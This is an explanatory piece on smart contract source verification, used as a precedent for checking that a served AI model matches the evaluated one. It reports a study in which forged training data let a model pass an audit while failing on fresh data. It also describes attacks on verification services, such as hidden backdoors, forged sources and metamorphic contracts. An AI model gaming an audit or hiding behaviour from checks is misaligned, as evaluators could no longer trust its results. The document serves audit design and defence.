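# Smart contract source verification as a precedent for checking that a running AI model is the one that was evaluated

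## What has to be shown, and what a blockchain already supplies

An evaluator tests one saved copy of an AI model. Weeks or months later, the public starts using a service with the same name, and nothing in its replies shows whether the company's servers hold the copy that the evaluator tested. Users of public blockchains ran into a similar problem. Developers publish what they say is the source code for programs that control a good deal of money, and a stranger has to decide whether that code is what actually runs. The usual answer is source verification, in which anyone can recompile the published code and compare the result with the code on the blockchain. This is a natural precedent for checking AI services, though it works partly because the blockchain settles some questions before anyone recompiles the code.

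A model's name is weak evidence of which system is running. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then rolled it back within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name never changed, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. They also tested the most fine-grained identifier that OpenAI offered, a short code that came with each answer and that the company documented as identifying the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026 they collected the codes from 69,600 answers across six model names, always with the same prompt, account and settings. The name with the fewest codes, a dated snapshot of the kind that researchers treat as fixed, returned 37 different ones, and gpt-4.1 returned 223. This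 does not show that OpenAI kept swapping the model, because the company does not publicly document exactly what the code depends on, and a change of hardware or server software might be enough to alter it. But an auditor who had recorded the name, or even the code, could not use it to trace the system that the audit covered.

### The basic terms

A blockchain is a public database. Many computers, called nodes, each hold a copy and update it together. Ethereum is a blockchain that also runs programs, called smart contracts. *Technical intro to Ethereum* compares a smart contract to a vending machine. A simple contract might send a digital ticket to anyone who pays its price. A developer writes the contract in source code, which people can read. A line such as "price = 42" sets the price. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into bytecode, the instructions that the nodes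 execute. In Ethereum's bytecode, the two bytes 60 2a put the number 42 on the stack, where the running program keeps its working values. The developer sends the bytecode to the network, and the nodes store it at an address where anyone can call it.

An AI model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-2-70B, for example, has about 70 billion. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model, made up of its weights and the files needed to run them, such as the folder someone downloads to run Llama-2-70B on their own machines.

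A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. Ethereum's hash function turns an input of any size into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash, so two people who compute equal hashes can assume they have identical files.

A commitment is a published hash that binds its author to some data without revealing the data. A company might publish one for its model on the day of an audit and keep the weights private. If it later shows an inspector a different file, that file's hash will not match the published one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the idea through an insurance company whose model has passed an audit and whose customers want to know that the company still uses it. The paper requires the commitment to be hiding,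 so that it leaks nothing about the model, and binding, so that the company cannot feasibly open it to a different model later. Its version mixes a random value into the computation. Without that value, someone who suspected which file had been hashed could confirm the guess by hashing the file themselves.

### Four things to show

The provider runs the model, and the verifier checks what the provider is running. To connect a running system with an earlier examination, the verifier needs answers about provenance, identity, execution and coverage. In the table, "artefact" means a contract's bytecode or a model's checkpoint.

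| What to show | Contract on a public blockchain | Model behind a company's service |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance: what the artefact was built from | Anyone can recompile the published source code and compare | Outsiders would need the training data and code, and a way to repeat the training |
| Identity: that it is the same artefact | Anyone can read the code at the address | The weights are usually secret; a commitment is the most that outsiders see |
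| Execution: that it is what runs | Every full node repeats every transaction | One company runs it and nobody repeats the computation |
| Coverage: that nothing else shapes the result unseen | Stored values and other contracts matter too; they are public, but someone has to look | Prompts, filters, settings and server software matter too, and outsiders see little of them |

A provider can hold the right file but run another one, or run the right file behind a filter that changes what users receive. Other work on AI auditing makes some of the same distinctions. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to audit outsourced training and inference. Its method first uses hashes to check that nobody has altered the stored records, and only then repeats the computation, since comparing the result with a falsified record would be useless. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends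 that evaluators keep separate records for identity (checkpoint, prompt and data) and execution, and adds that a failure in either can change a reported score even when the checkpoint stays the same.

### What the chain settles for a contract

A blockchain makes it easy to identify the code a contract runs. The eth_getCode request returns the bytecode at any address, and verifiers can send it to their own node so they don't have to trust anyone else's. Contracts can also compare code. *EIP-1052* (Johnson and Bylica, 2018) proposed an instruction that returns the hash of another contract's code. One intended use was to analyse some code once and then accept any contract whose code matches. With narrow exceptions, the code at an address doesn't change after the developer deploys it.

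Ethereum checks execution as part of reaching agreement. *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, gives the rule as Y(S, T) = S′, where S is an old valid state, T is a set of new valid transactions, and S′ is the resulting state, which is the same on every computer. The state includes every account and reduces to a single root hash, which is recorded on the blockchain. A node that ran altered code would generally produce a different root, and the other nodes would reject its block. According to *EIP-8025* (von Daniels, 2026), every full node verifies each block by re-executing every transaction in it. The proposal would let nodes opt in to checking a short mathematical proof of correct execution as well, with the eventual aim of ending the re-execution. Execution would still be checked, but by a different method. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia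 Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* reported fast proofs on a test network, where validators, the nodes that vote on new blocks, were still running the ordinary software.

The chain establishes which bytecode sits at an address, and that this bytecode produces the results, before the developer has published any source code. But few people can read bytecode. Source verification shows that a readable text compiles to exactly those bytes. This is possible because the same files and compiler settings always give the same output. In terms of the table, source verification adds only provenance. *Verifying smart contracts* distinguishes it from formal verification, which concerns whether a contract behaves as it should. A contract can pass source verification and still behave incorrectly.

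Auditors need this link because most of them read source code. ChainSecurity's *LIP-23* audit, for instance, defines its scope as the source files in a particular repository. Someone has to connect those files with an address before the audit's findings can be applied to a deployed contract.

The verifier has to work out how much of a contract's behavior the checked code determines. A contract keeps stored values that can change after deployment, and Ethereum's *ERC-7744*, a standard for looking up contracts by the hash of their code, cautions that its index refers only to the bytecode. Many contracts are also proxies, which forward calls to another contract. The address of that other contract can usually be changed, and the proxy's own hash stays the same when it is. EVM Threat Models, an anonymous reference site, cites a 2024 estimate that more than 54% of Ethereum contracts are proxies.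 If that is roughly right, a verifier who checks only the code at the first address will often have checked very little of what the contract does.

A public record also does not help people who never consult it. *An in-depth analysis of ERC-7512* relays the case of FEGtoken, in which an exploit cost around $2 million. According to a security entrepreneur, users were dealing with a different, unaudited contract from the one advertised as audited. Ackee Blockchain's *Why we need to start using ERC-7512 onchain audit representation right now* complains, from the auditing firm's perspective, that projects keep displaying an "audited by" logo after moving to a version the firm never saw. This is the same as the model-name problem, except that anyone who compared the code could have caught the mismatch.

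### The same questions for a hosted model

Commercial AI services have no counterpart to eth_getCode. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how users can generally only send queries and read answers, sometimes with probabilities attached. It also lists commercial reasons why a provider might serve a different model: a smaller one costs less to run, and a busy service may send some requests to a less loaded variant. The European Union's *Model Documentation Form* has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity. It suggests a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or the endpoint's web address if the model is a service. A web address only names the service, so the form's evidence is weakest for the models that outsiders cannot inspect.

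A commitment would help establish a model's identity. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing scheme, has the provider publish one at deployment while keeping the weights confidential. Somebody still has to confirm that the committed file is the model in question, because "a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name" (Lim and Yong, *Seal, Then Sample*, 2026). If the company that registers the model also runs it, someone outside the company has to confirm this.

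Even a sound commitment to a model does not prove that the provider ran that model. The provider may have committed to one checkpoint and loaded another, and Lim and Yong note that the text a service returns does not identify the computation behind it. Thousands of strangers can repeat a calculation on Ethereum because they all have the program and its inputs, but when a model's weights are secret, nobody outside the company can repeat its computation. Giving the weights to a trusted second party would only partly solve this, since *Inference for Reasoning Models* cautions that even a complete record of a run does not make the execution deterministic. Two computers that run the same model correctly may produce slightly different results, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate, which is never necessary on Ethereum.

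Coverage is probably the worst of the four. Ristea and Mavroudis list what can surround the weights in a hosted service: system prompts (standing instructions the provider adds to each conversation), material retrieved from databases, classifiers that catch misuse, inference settings, hardware and serving software. Providers update these on their own schedules. What surrounds a contract can be just as complex, but it is on the public record.

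### Matching to source, and matching artefact to artefact

If the whole contract procedure were applied to an AI model, the developer would publish the training data and code, someone would train the model again, and a verifier would compare the two sets of weights. If this worked, it would show the model's provenance, which is more than anyone needs to confirm that the evaluated model is the one running.

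A contract auditor reads source code, so the findings apply to the deployed program only if it was compiled from that source. An AI evaluator loads the weights, puts questions to the model and scores the answers, so the score applies to those weights however they were produced. If the tested checkpoint has the hash h, and the verifier can establish that the server is running a checkpoint with the same hash, then the evaluation applies to the model on the server, subject to coverage, and nobody needs to see the training data. Retraining would instead test whether the developer has told the truth about how it made the model.

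The closer parallel is the existing blockchain practice of comparing an audited contract's code hash with the code at the address. Lido, a service for staking ether (Ethereum's currency), lists "deployment validation notes" next to the audits on its audit page, so someone treats the comparison as a separate job. *Temperature Check*, by the security firm MixBytes, reports on one such job for a Lido token deployed to the Lisk network. The firm found the deployed bytecode identical to the audited version. That finding is one of five items in a list, and much of the rest concerns coverage: whether the network works like one already reviewed, whether the contracts started with the right parameters, and which addresses hold special powers. Some reviewers work from the compiled bytecode instead of the source. Runtime Verification examined Lido's governance contracts with a tool that executes the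 bytecode, so its findings are about the compiled code itself, much as an evaluator's findings are about a model's weights.

Developers have disagreed about what an audit record should name. The draft Ethereum standard *Onchain Representation for Audits* identifies the audited contract by its blockchain and address, because a contract's behaviour depends on the chain it runs on. In the discussion thread *ERC-7512*, a participant proposed adding the bytecode hash so that users could check the deployed code against the audited code. Both are useful, since the address shows where to find the environment the contract runs in and the hash identifies the code. A record of an AI evaluation needs equivalents of both.

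Provenance does not make up for a weak evaluation, though it may be worth pursuing for other reasons. A verifier might want it because an evaluation only samples behaviour, whereas someone who reads source code can in principle see every instruction. Luck and colleagues show how badly a sample can mislead. Knowing the audit data in advance, they forged training data that produced a model with over 99% accuracy in the audit and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The attack works even when cryptography guarantees that the deployed model is the audited one. Retraining would not have exposed it either, because they forged only the data and trained on it honestly. Their remedy is to test on data that is independent of the model and its training set.

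The artefact match is harder to check for an AI model than for a smart contract. A contract auditor can obtain both hashes, one from the audited code and one from the chain. An evaluator who receives the weights can compute one hash but must get the other from the provider's servers. An evaluator who tests through a pre-release interface, which Ristea and Mavroudis describe as common, has neither hash to begin with. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests inside hardware that signs a report containing the hashes of the weights and code, and giving later users reports to compare with it.

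The match must also be exact. Many providers save money by quantization, which means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits. A quantized copy has a different hash from the original and behaves slightly differently. The mismatch shows a verifier that the server holds a different artefact, but not whether the difference matters for safety. The simplest solution is for the provider to give evaluators the version it will serve.

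## How a deployed contract is matched to published source code

Verification starts from source code that someone, usually the developer, has published, because the original source cannot be recovered from the deployed bytecode alone. Compiling discards the comments and the names of internal variables and functions. AI models can try to write new source code from the bytecode. *SCDBench* (Qin, Song and Gervais, 2026) tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on the bytecode of 600 real Ethereum contracts, and the best model fully reproduced the tested behavior of only 42. Newer models may do much better, but even a perfect reconstruction would be a new text with invented names, not the one that the developer wrote and the auditors read.

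### Fetching the bytecode

A contract has two pieces of bytecode, the runtime code and the creation code. Nodes store the runtime code at the contract's address and execute it whenever someone calls the contract. The creation code runs once, at deployment. It sets the contract's starting values and returns the runtime code for the nodes to store. In the source code, the developer sets those starting values in a block called the constructor.

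Any node returns a contract's runtime code in answer to eth_getCode, but the creation code can be harder to get. Someone who deploys a contract directly sends a transaction with no recipient and puts the creation code in its data field, where it stays on the public record. When one contract deploys another, the creation code appears only in a step-by-step trace of the transaction. Ordinary node interfaces don't readily supply these traces, according to *A Technical Walkthrough of Source Code Verification* by Sourcify, an open-source verification service, so a verifier may have to trust whoever has indexed them. Even for a direct deployment, the verifier has to find the right transaction, and *Abusing the Ethereum Smart Contract Verification Services for Fun and Profit* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2024) found services that look it up in third-party databases.

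Checking the creation code is worth the extra work because the runtime code usually contains none of the constructor's code. In an example from Sourcify, a constructor records the contract's owner. One version names the account that directly requested the deployment, and the other names the account that started the whole transaction. These can be different accounts, and the owner may have special powers. Both versions produce the same runtime code because the contract keeps the owner's address in its stored values, so a verifier who compared only runtime code could accept source code with the wrong constructor.

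### Collecting the source files and settings

The verifier also needs the source files, the exact compiler version and the compiler settings. One of Sourcify's examples uses version 0.8.26+commit.8a97fa7a, in which the last part identifies the revision of the compiler's own source code. The settings include whether the compiler optimized the code and which version of Ethereum's virtual machine it was compiling for.

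Developers write most Ethereum contracts in Solidity. Since December 2016, the Solidity compiler has automatically produced a metadata file along with the bytecode, according to Sourcify's *Solidity contract metadata*. The file lists the compiler version, the settings, and the name and hash of every source file.

The file hashes let a service confirm that it has the right sources before compiling them. Sourcify hashes each file the user submits and looks for the hash in the metadata. It also tries variants with different line endings and spacing, since operating systems differ in how they save text. If a file is still missing, Sourcify looks for it on IPFS, a file-sharing network that locates files by their hashes. If that fails, it tells the user which files are missing.

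### Why recompiling gives the same bytes

Recompiling works long after deployment because anyone can still download and run each numbered release of the Solidity compiler. A given release's output depends only on the source files, their names and the settings.

Etherscan's *verify with api*, a guide from the most widely used verification service, attributes most failed comparisons to an input that does not match the deployment, such as the compiler version or an optimizer setting. File names are the input people are most likely to overlook. The compiler writes them into the metadata, so renaming a file changes the metadata hash, as *Verifying smart contracts* points out. Two developers who compile identical source code from differently named folders can therefore get slightly different bytecode.

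An Ethereum developer who kept the source and settings can publish them long after deployment and still get a match, but other systems need more preparation. On Solana, another blockchain that runs programs, the ordinary build tools can put machine-specific code into the result, so the same source may produce different files on different machines. *Verifiable builds*, from the Solana programming toolkit Anchor, explains this problem. Anchor's solution is to build inside a Docker image, a packaged working environment in which every tool and library has a fixed version. The developer must then deploy the file built in the image, because it may be impossible to reproduce one from the ordinary build.

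To check a Solana program, a verifier rebuilds it in the same environment as the original build and compares hashes. The tool described in docs.rs' *Solana Verify CLI* removes any trailing zeros from the deployed program before hashing it. In *Verified builds for Solana programs*, OtterSec offers to run the build for people who would rather not do it on their own machines. Comparing hashes is simple, but it shows only whether the two programs match. Ethereum verifiers compare the bytes themselves, because a correct recompilation often differs from the deployed code in a few predictable places.

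### One contract, with and without a comment

Sourcify gives the example of a contract named Storage, which holds a single number that anyone can replace or read by calling its functions. Its developer deployed it on Holesky, an Ethereum test network. The contract takes no values at deployment and uses no outside libraries, so its recompiled bytecode should match the deployed bytecode exactly, and it does.

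The runtime code is 323 bytes long. The first 270 bytes are the program, and the last 53 are a metadata section that the compiler appends and the contract never executes. This section contains the compiler version, the hash of the metadata file (the metadata hash), and 18 bytes of labels and lengths.

Suppose someone now adds the line "// This is a comment" to the source file and compiles it again. The change spreads in four steps:

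1. The source file has changed, so its hash changes.
2. The metadata file lists that hash, so the metadata file changes.
3. The metadata hash is computed from the metadata file, so it changes too.
4. The compiler appends the metadata hash to the bytecode, so the end of the bytecode changes.

The program itself stays the same, because the compiler ignores comments when it produces instructions. The table shows the shortened bytes, with two characters per byte.

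| Part of the runtime code | On the blockchain | Recompiled from the original source | Recompiled with the comment | Must it agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program (270 bytes) | 60806040…505056fe | 60806040…505056fe | 60806040…505056fe | Always |
| Metadata hash (32 bytes) | 83bf1f64…df644f48 | 83bf1f64…df644f48 | a78868ca…5e2a8a27 | Only for an exact match |
| Compiler version (3 bytes) | 00081a, meaning 0.8.26 | 00081a | 00081a | Only for an exact match |

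Sourcify's *Matches* defines an exact match as one where all the code agrees, including the metadata hash, and a match as one where everything except the metadata hash agrees. The original Storage source gets an exact match, and the version with the comment gets a match. Sourcify used to call these results "perfect" and "partial", but renamed them because users took "partial" to mean that the contract was unverified.

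Someone could submit source code with misleading comments or variable names and still get a match, since neither affects what the contract does. An exact match rules this out as long as the metadata hash is the one the compiler produced, because changing a single character of the source would change the hash. An exact match also covers the constructor, which is in the source but not in the runtime program.

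However, the metadata hash can't replace recompilation. Sourcify's *Verify Contracts Perrrrrfectly* points out that a deployer could edit the metadata section before deployment to refer to unrelated, harmless source code. Recompiling that source would expose the swap by producing a different program, unless the source differed from the original only in its constructor, in which case the two runtime programs would be identical. That is a good reason to compare the creation code as well whenever it is available.

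Many contracts never get an exact match. *Verifying smart contracts* reports that most developers don't know about exact matches and don't keep the metadata file, so matches without the hash have been the most common kind. Some developers deliberately leave the hash out because Ethereum lets them deploy a contract to an address computed partly from its creation code. If that code included the hash, renaming a folder would change the address.

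### Differences that the verifier has to allow

Most contracts are harder to match than Storage, because deployment fills in or adds some bytes that recompilation can't produce from the source alone. The examples in this table also come from Sourcify.

| Part that differs | After recompiling | On the blockchain | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructor arguments, at the end of the creation code | Nothing | An owner's address, 2ccbc64d…f5dd1b99 | Accepts the extra bytes as arguments |
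| Immutable variable, inside the runtime code | 00…00 | 00…ff, the number 255 | Fills in the value at the position the compiler gives |
| Library address, in both codes | A placeholder | 99f7c008…7e15b25f | Replaces the placeholder with the address |
| A library's own address, at the start of its runtime code | 00…00 | 99f7c008…7e15b25f | Fills in the address |

Constructor arguments are values the deployer supplies, such as the owner's address. A service can ask the submitter for them, as Etherscan does, or it can accept any creation code that begins with the recompiled bytes. Ma and colleagues recommend that a service that does the latter also check whether the leftover bytes can be read as valid arguments.

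An immutable variable gets its value at deployment and never changes afterwards. The compiler leaves a blank for the value and reports where the blank is, and the creation code fills it in. Verifiers usually copy the value from the blockchain into the recompiled code before comparing. As Ma and colleagues observe, the two values then always match, so the comparison doesn't test them. An immutable variable might hold a fee or the address of the person in charge, so a careful reader still has to look up the value and decide whether it is acceptable. Sourcify used to calculate these values by simulating the deployment, but it switched to copying after the researchers showed that attackers could exploit the simulation.

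A library is a separate contract whose code other contracts can use. The verifier can confirm that a contract points to a particular library address, but the code at that address needs its own check. Libraries also contain their own address, which the compiler can't know in advance.

The metadata section is harder to set aside than the others because the compiler has not traditionally reported its position. It is normally at the end of the runtime code, but a contract that creates other contracts also contains their bytecode, and each piece can have its own metadata section. Searching for bytes that look like metadata is risky because an attacker could disguise working code as metadata. Sourcify instead adds a space to the end of every source file and compiles again. This changes every metadata hash but not the program, so the bytes that differ between the two results show where the hashes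 are. Ma and colleagues describe a similar method at Blockscout, another verification service, which changes the configuration instead of the files. A proposed redesign of Ethereum's bytecode would have made much of this unnecessary by separating code from data, but it never shipped, and Sourcify (2025) reported that it was still relying on workarounds.

Sourcify records each permitted difference as a "transformation". Anyone can apply the listed transformations to the recompiled bytecode and check whether the result is identical to the bytecode on the blockchain. This is better than a "verified" label alone, because a reader can see which bytes the service allowed to differ.

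### The verification services

A user can do all of this without trusting a service. Sourcify's software runs in a web browser, and Sourcify says that Otterscan, a website for browsing the blockchain, has a button for verifying a contract on the user's own machine. Most people rely on a service's label instead, and the three main services differ in their labels and in the comparison they make.

| | Etherscan | Sourcify | Blockscout |
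|---|---|---|---|
| Service's code | Closed | Open | Open |
| What it compares | Creation code and constructor arguments, or runtime code alone | Creation code and runtime code, each with and without the metadata hash | Creation code, including the runtime code inside it |
| Can a later submission replace the source? | No | Yes, if an exact match replaces a match | No |
| Sharing | Shows source code for individual contracts | Publishes its whole dataset | Shares results through the Verifier Alliance |

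The replacement rules and the comparison in Blockscout's column come from Ma and colleagues, so both may have changed since 2024. The replacement rules matter because anyone can submit source code for any contract, including a stranger who submits code before the developer does.

"Exact match" means different things on Etherscan and Sourcify. Etherscan's *Types of Contract Verification* defines it as a match of both the creation code and the constructor arguments. This does not depend on the metadata hash, so the Storage source with the added comment could be an exact match on Etherscan but only a match on Sourcify. Etherscan's "runtime match" covers only the runtime code. Etherscan also automatically gives a "similar match" to a contract that has the same bytecode as one already verified. It then displays the verified contract's source code, although Etherscan's *Similar Match Bytecode*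 warns that different constructor arguments could make the two contracts behave differently.

Etherscan's code is closed, so Ma and colleagues had to infer its matching method by deploying test contracts, submitting source code for them and seeing what passed. Sourcify, a rival verification service, complains that most people wrongly assume the most used service is open source. It argues that several services should verify each contract, since all of them will make mistakes.

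The services have started to share more of their work. Sourcify formed the Verifier Alliance with Blockscout and Routescan, which both run websites for browsing blockchains. In 2025, the three released the first version of a shared database of verified contracts. Sourcify does not list Etherscan as a member, but it now forwards the contracts it verifies to Etherscan. In July 2026, Sourcify (2026) reported that Hardhat and Foundry, two popular development tools, would submit contracts to both Sourcify and Etherscan by default.

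A contract can appear as verified on two services after a single comparison. This happens when one service imports another's result, as Blockscout did with Sourcify's at the time of the 2024 study. When a tool instead submits the same files to both services, each can compile them and reach its own result. A verifier who wants an independent second check should find out whether the second service compiled the files itself or imported the result.

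### How many contracts have verified source

Very few Ethereum contracts have been verified this way. Ma and colleagues reported that people had manually verified less than 1% of contracts on Etherscan, 0.7% on Sourcify and 0.3% on Blockscout. The share does not seem to have risen much, since Qin and colleagues, citing Etherscan's statistics, put the unverified share above 99% in May 2026.

These percentages probably exaggerate how much distinct code is hidden, because so many contracts are copies. Qin and colleagues found only 37,653 different bytecodes in a random sample of one million deployed contracts, and about 45% of the sample were one standard type of very small proxy. The figures also aren't weighted by how many people use each contract or how much money it holds, which would better measure how much the gap matters.

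Sourcify had 38.5 million verified contracts in July 2026, up from 11 million at the end of 2025. Its total covers every blockchain it supports, so it can't be compared with the Ethereum percentages.

### Safety and audits

A contract that exactly matches its published source code can still be used to steal. If a developer writes a function that lets them withdraw everyone's deposits and submits the true source code for publication, every service should verify it. Sourcify warns users that verified source code can be malicious or contain bugs. Solana's *verified builds* cautions that a verified build "should not be considered more secure than an unverified build". Verification lets users find the withdrawal function only if someone reads the source code.

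A contract can match its published source without having been audited, since the comparison does not involve audit reports. If it was audited, an exact match makes it quite easy to check whether the auditors examined the same source. Anyone with the audited files can hash them and compare the results with the hashes in the metadata file.

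## How contract verification has failed

A "verified" label can mislead in two ways. Sometimes a verification service accepts source code that doesn't correspond to the contract. In other cases the source code matches the bytecode at the address, but users' transactions run other code as well or instead. Researchers have found many mistakes of the first kind, but in all the thefts described below, the source code did match the bytecode at the address.

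### Source code that should not have passed

Ma and colleagues tried to fool the three main verification services, Etherscan, Sourcify and Blockscout. They considered two kinds of attacker. A stranger might attach forged source code to someone else's contract, perhaps to discredit the developer or spread a phishing link. A thief might deploy a malicious contract and get harmless source code accepted for it. The researchers found a real forgery on a test network. Someone had submitted source code for a deployed contract named L1Weth, but the contract in that code was named LlWeth, with a lowercase L in place of the digit. The code also contained a phishing link and an obvious bug.

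To test for forgery, the researchers deployed copies of ten widely used contracts on a test network and submitted fake source code for them. If a service accepted the fake, they then submitted the real source code, and they counted the service as vulnerable only if it refused to replace the fake. To test for concealment, they built backdoors into their own contracts and submitted source code without the backdoors. A service failed if it accepted this code without a warning.

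The researchers found eight types of flaw and 19 instances: four at Etherscan, seven at Sourcify and eight at Blockscout. Etherscan's lower count does not necessarily mean it was the safest, because the researchers could test it only from outside. Five of Blockscout's eight came from importing Sourcify's results. The services confirmed every instance except Etherscan's four, 15 in all, and had patched 10 by the time the study appeared.

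Some of the flaws came from bytes that the services skipped. In 2021, a security researcher hid a backdoor in working code that a verifier mistook for metadata. Blockscout tried to prevent this mistake by compiling the source twice and changing it in between, but the change was so elaborate that a contract's author could exploit it. Ma and colleagues recommended adding just a single space instead, which Sourcify now does.

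Sourcify and Blockscout also accepted a source file if the contract's creation code began with the bytes produced by recompiling that file. Some Solidity files compile to empty output, which matches the start of any creation code, so such a file could pass as the source of any of about 58.9 million unverified contracts. To prevent this, a service has to reject empty output and check the bytes that follow the match.

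Other flaws came from trusting what the submitter supplied. Sourcify's old simulation treated whatever the submitted constructor returned as the recompiled code, without checking that the compiler had produced it. Sourcify also used the submitter's file paths when it saved source code, so a submission for one contract could overwrite the stored source of another. Readers would then see the wrong source, even though the comparison had worked properly for both contracts.

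Solidity lets developers include low-level instructions in their source code, which creates a harder problem. With older compiler versions, a stranger could sometimes write out another contract's instructions one by one and submit the list as its source. The list compiles to the right bytes, so the match is in a sense correct, but the list isn't what the developer wrote. Ma and colleagues counted 49,598 contracts that were open to this. Banning the feature would hurt honest developers who use it to make their contracts cheaper to run, so the researchers suggested letting developers replace such source code or warning readers about it.

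Etherscan copies verification results between contracts with identical runtime code, so if it accepts forged source code for one, it can display the same forgery for all of them. Etherscan's *Update on Similar Match Contract Verification* reports that vandals abused this feature in a cruder way. They verified copied contracts again with the correct constructor arguments, but added comments and graffiti art and renamed the files. Etherscan now accepts these resubmissions only from developers who have proved that they own the address. This keeps vandals out but doesn't make the code comparison any stricter.

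Finally, a service can make a correct comparison and display the result badly. Etherscan and Blockscout showed a contract's name without its folder, so a submission could include two contracts with the same name and lead readers to the wrong one. In the researchers' example, the decoy was a token with a much lower maximum supply than the real one.

The table lists all eight flaws, with the services' progress as the study reported it.

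| Cause | What the service failed to check | Recommended repair | Patched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped bytes | That skipped bytes really were metadata or a library's address | Recompile with one added space; handle library addresses one at a time | Sourcify and Blockscout |
| Skipped bytes | That the recompiled code was complete | Reject empty code; check the leftover bytes | Sourcify and Blockscout |
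| Skipped code | That the displayed library was the one in use | Verify libraries too, or warn readers | Blockscout, but not Etherscan or Sourcify |
| Submitter's data | That the recompiled code came from the compiler | Stop simulating the deployment | Sourcify and Blockscout |
| Submitter's data | That file paths stayed in the right folder | Check every path | Sourcify and Blockscout |
| Submitter's data | That the text was more than a list of instructions | Allow replacement, or warn readers | None of the three |
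| Result carried over | That the code at the address was still the same | Compare again and show any difference | None of the three |
| Display | That readers could tell which file had matched | Show names unambiguously | Blockscout, but not Etherscan |

Ma and colleagues found no sign that anyone on Ethereum's main network had exploited the misidentified bytes, the file paths or the duplicate names. They did find that replaced code and unverified libraries had each led to large thefts.

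### New code at an approved address

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Holders of its token, TORN, vote on changes to the service. Each proposal is a contract whose code had to be verified, according to the auditing company Composable Security. In May 2023, someone submitted a proposal that supposedly worked like an earlier one that had passed, but it also contained a function that could delete the contract. Voters approved the proposal. Before anyone carried it out, its author deleted the contract and put different code at the same address.

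The governance system then ran the new code, because voters had approved an address, which hadn't changed. OpenZeppelin (2023), another security company, reports that the new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, enough to control the organisation. The source code matched the contract when voters read it, but the code that ran "was not what token holders had voted for" (Blockworks, *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?*).

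OpenZeppelin estimates the loss at about $750,000, while Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, counts 483,000 TORN worth about $2.17 million. Part of the gap is probably due to the token's price, which fell by more than 36% after the attack. The attacker later offered to give control back.

In February 2019, Ethereum introduced one of the narrow exceptions to the rule that a contract's code never changes. It added an instruction that lets developers deploy a contract to an address they can work out in advance. Together with the existing instruction for deleting contracts, this allowed someone to delete a contract and deploy new code at the same address. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) calls the result a metamorphic contract. Developers could also use the technique for honest upgrades, although the contract lost all its stored values each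 time.

Ethereum has since closed most of this gap. *EIP-6780* (Ballet, Buterin and Feist, 2023) proposed that the deletion instruction should only send away the contract's ether, leaving its code and stored values in place. Ethereum adopted the change in its 2024 Dencun upgrade. A contract can still delete itself only in the same transaction that created it. It is gone when that transaction ends, so voters could never have inspected it at its address beforehand.

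The change disrupted few legitimate projects. Before the upgrade, the security firm Dedaub (2023) found that developers created metamorphic contracts less than a tenth as often as contracts that existed for a single transaction. But a verified label from before the upgrade may still describe code that someone replaced years ago.

Verifying very new contracts also carries a small risk. Ethereum's nodes sometimes discard a recent block in favour of another, about five times an hour according to figures that Ma and colleagues cite. If a service checks a contract in a block that is later discarded, its result may describe code that never became permanent. Services can avoid this by waiting until the block is final.

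After the Tornado Cash attack, a cofounder of the auditing firm CertiK told Fortune (2023) that organisations like Tornado Cash should have outsiders audit their code, but that auditing every proposal is expensive and slows voting. An audit would have helped only if the auditor had objected to the deletion function. It would have been cheaper to record the hash of the proposal's code when voting began and refuse to run the proposal if the hash had changed.

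### The library that readers did not see

Saddle Finance was an exchange for tokens meant to have nearly the same price. One of its pools, which held a dollar-pegged token called sUSD, used a separate library to calculate prices. An early version of the library left an adjustment out of one of its trading functions. After an attacker exploited this bug at Nerve Bridge, a project built on Saddle's code, Saddle corrected the library and deployed the new version. But the sUSD pool still used the old version, and BlockSec's *How to Exploit the Same Vulnerability of MetaPool in Two Different Ways* (2022) could not establish why.

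The pool's own code was verified, but the source code displayed with it included a library that had the right name and wasn't the one the pool used. Ma and colleagues report that the displayed library was the corrected version, so a careful reader would have concluded that Saddle had fixed the bug. The contract's settings listed the address of the library actually in use.

On April 30, 2022, an attacker used the old bug to drain the pool. In one pair of trades that BlockSec reconstructed, the attacker turned 14.8 million sUSD into almost 16.9 million. BlockSec says 4,900 ether were under attack in total and that it rescued 1,360. Ma and colleagues give the loss as $7.2 million, but the figure in a Saddle governance proposal on Goverland is about $11.9 million.

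Ma and colleagues discuss Saddle alongside developers who may have deceived their users, but from BlockSec's account, the Saddle case looks more like a deployment mistake. A verifier would have caught either problem by fetching the code at the library's address and comparing it with the displayed source. Across all verified Ethereum contracts, Ma and colleagues found 244 whose submitted library seemed to differ from the one in use. They confirmed that at least six of these displayed a harmless library but called a harmful one.

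### Proxies and upgrades

A proxy may depend on outside code even more than a contract that uses a library does, taking nearly all of its behaviour from another contract, called the implementation. The proxy stores the implementation's address and the system's data, such as users' balances. When someone calls the proxy, it makes a delegated call, which runs the implementation's code but reads and changes the proxy's stored values. When the owner upgrades the system by replacing the stored address, the proxy keeps its verified label even though it now runs different code.

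Estimates of how many contracts are proxies vary widely. *An Empirical Study of Proxy Contracts at the Ethereum Ecosystem Scale* (Zhang, Shukla and colleagues) found 2,031,422 proxies among the 62.6 million contracts on Ethereum in September 2023, or 3.25%. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) put the share at 14.2% a year earlier, and the estimate near the start of this reference was above 54%. The studies use different dates and detection methods, and the very small proxies that developers create in bulk can greatly change the total.

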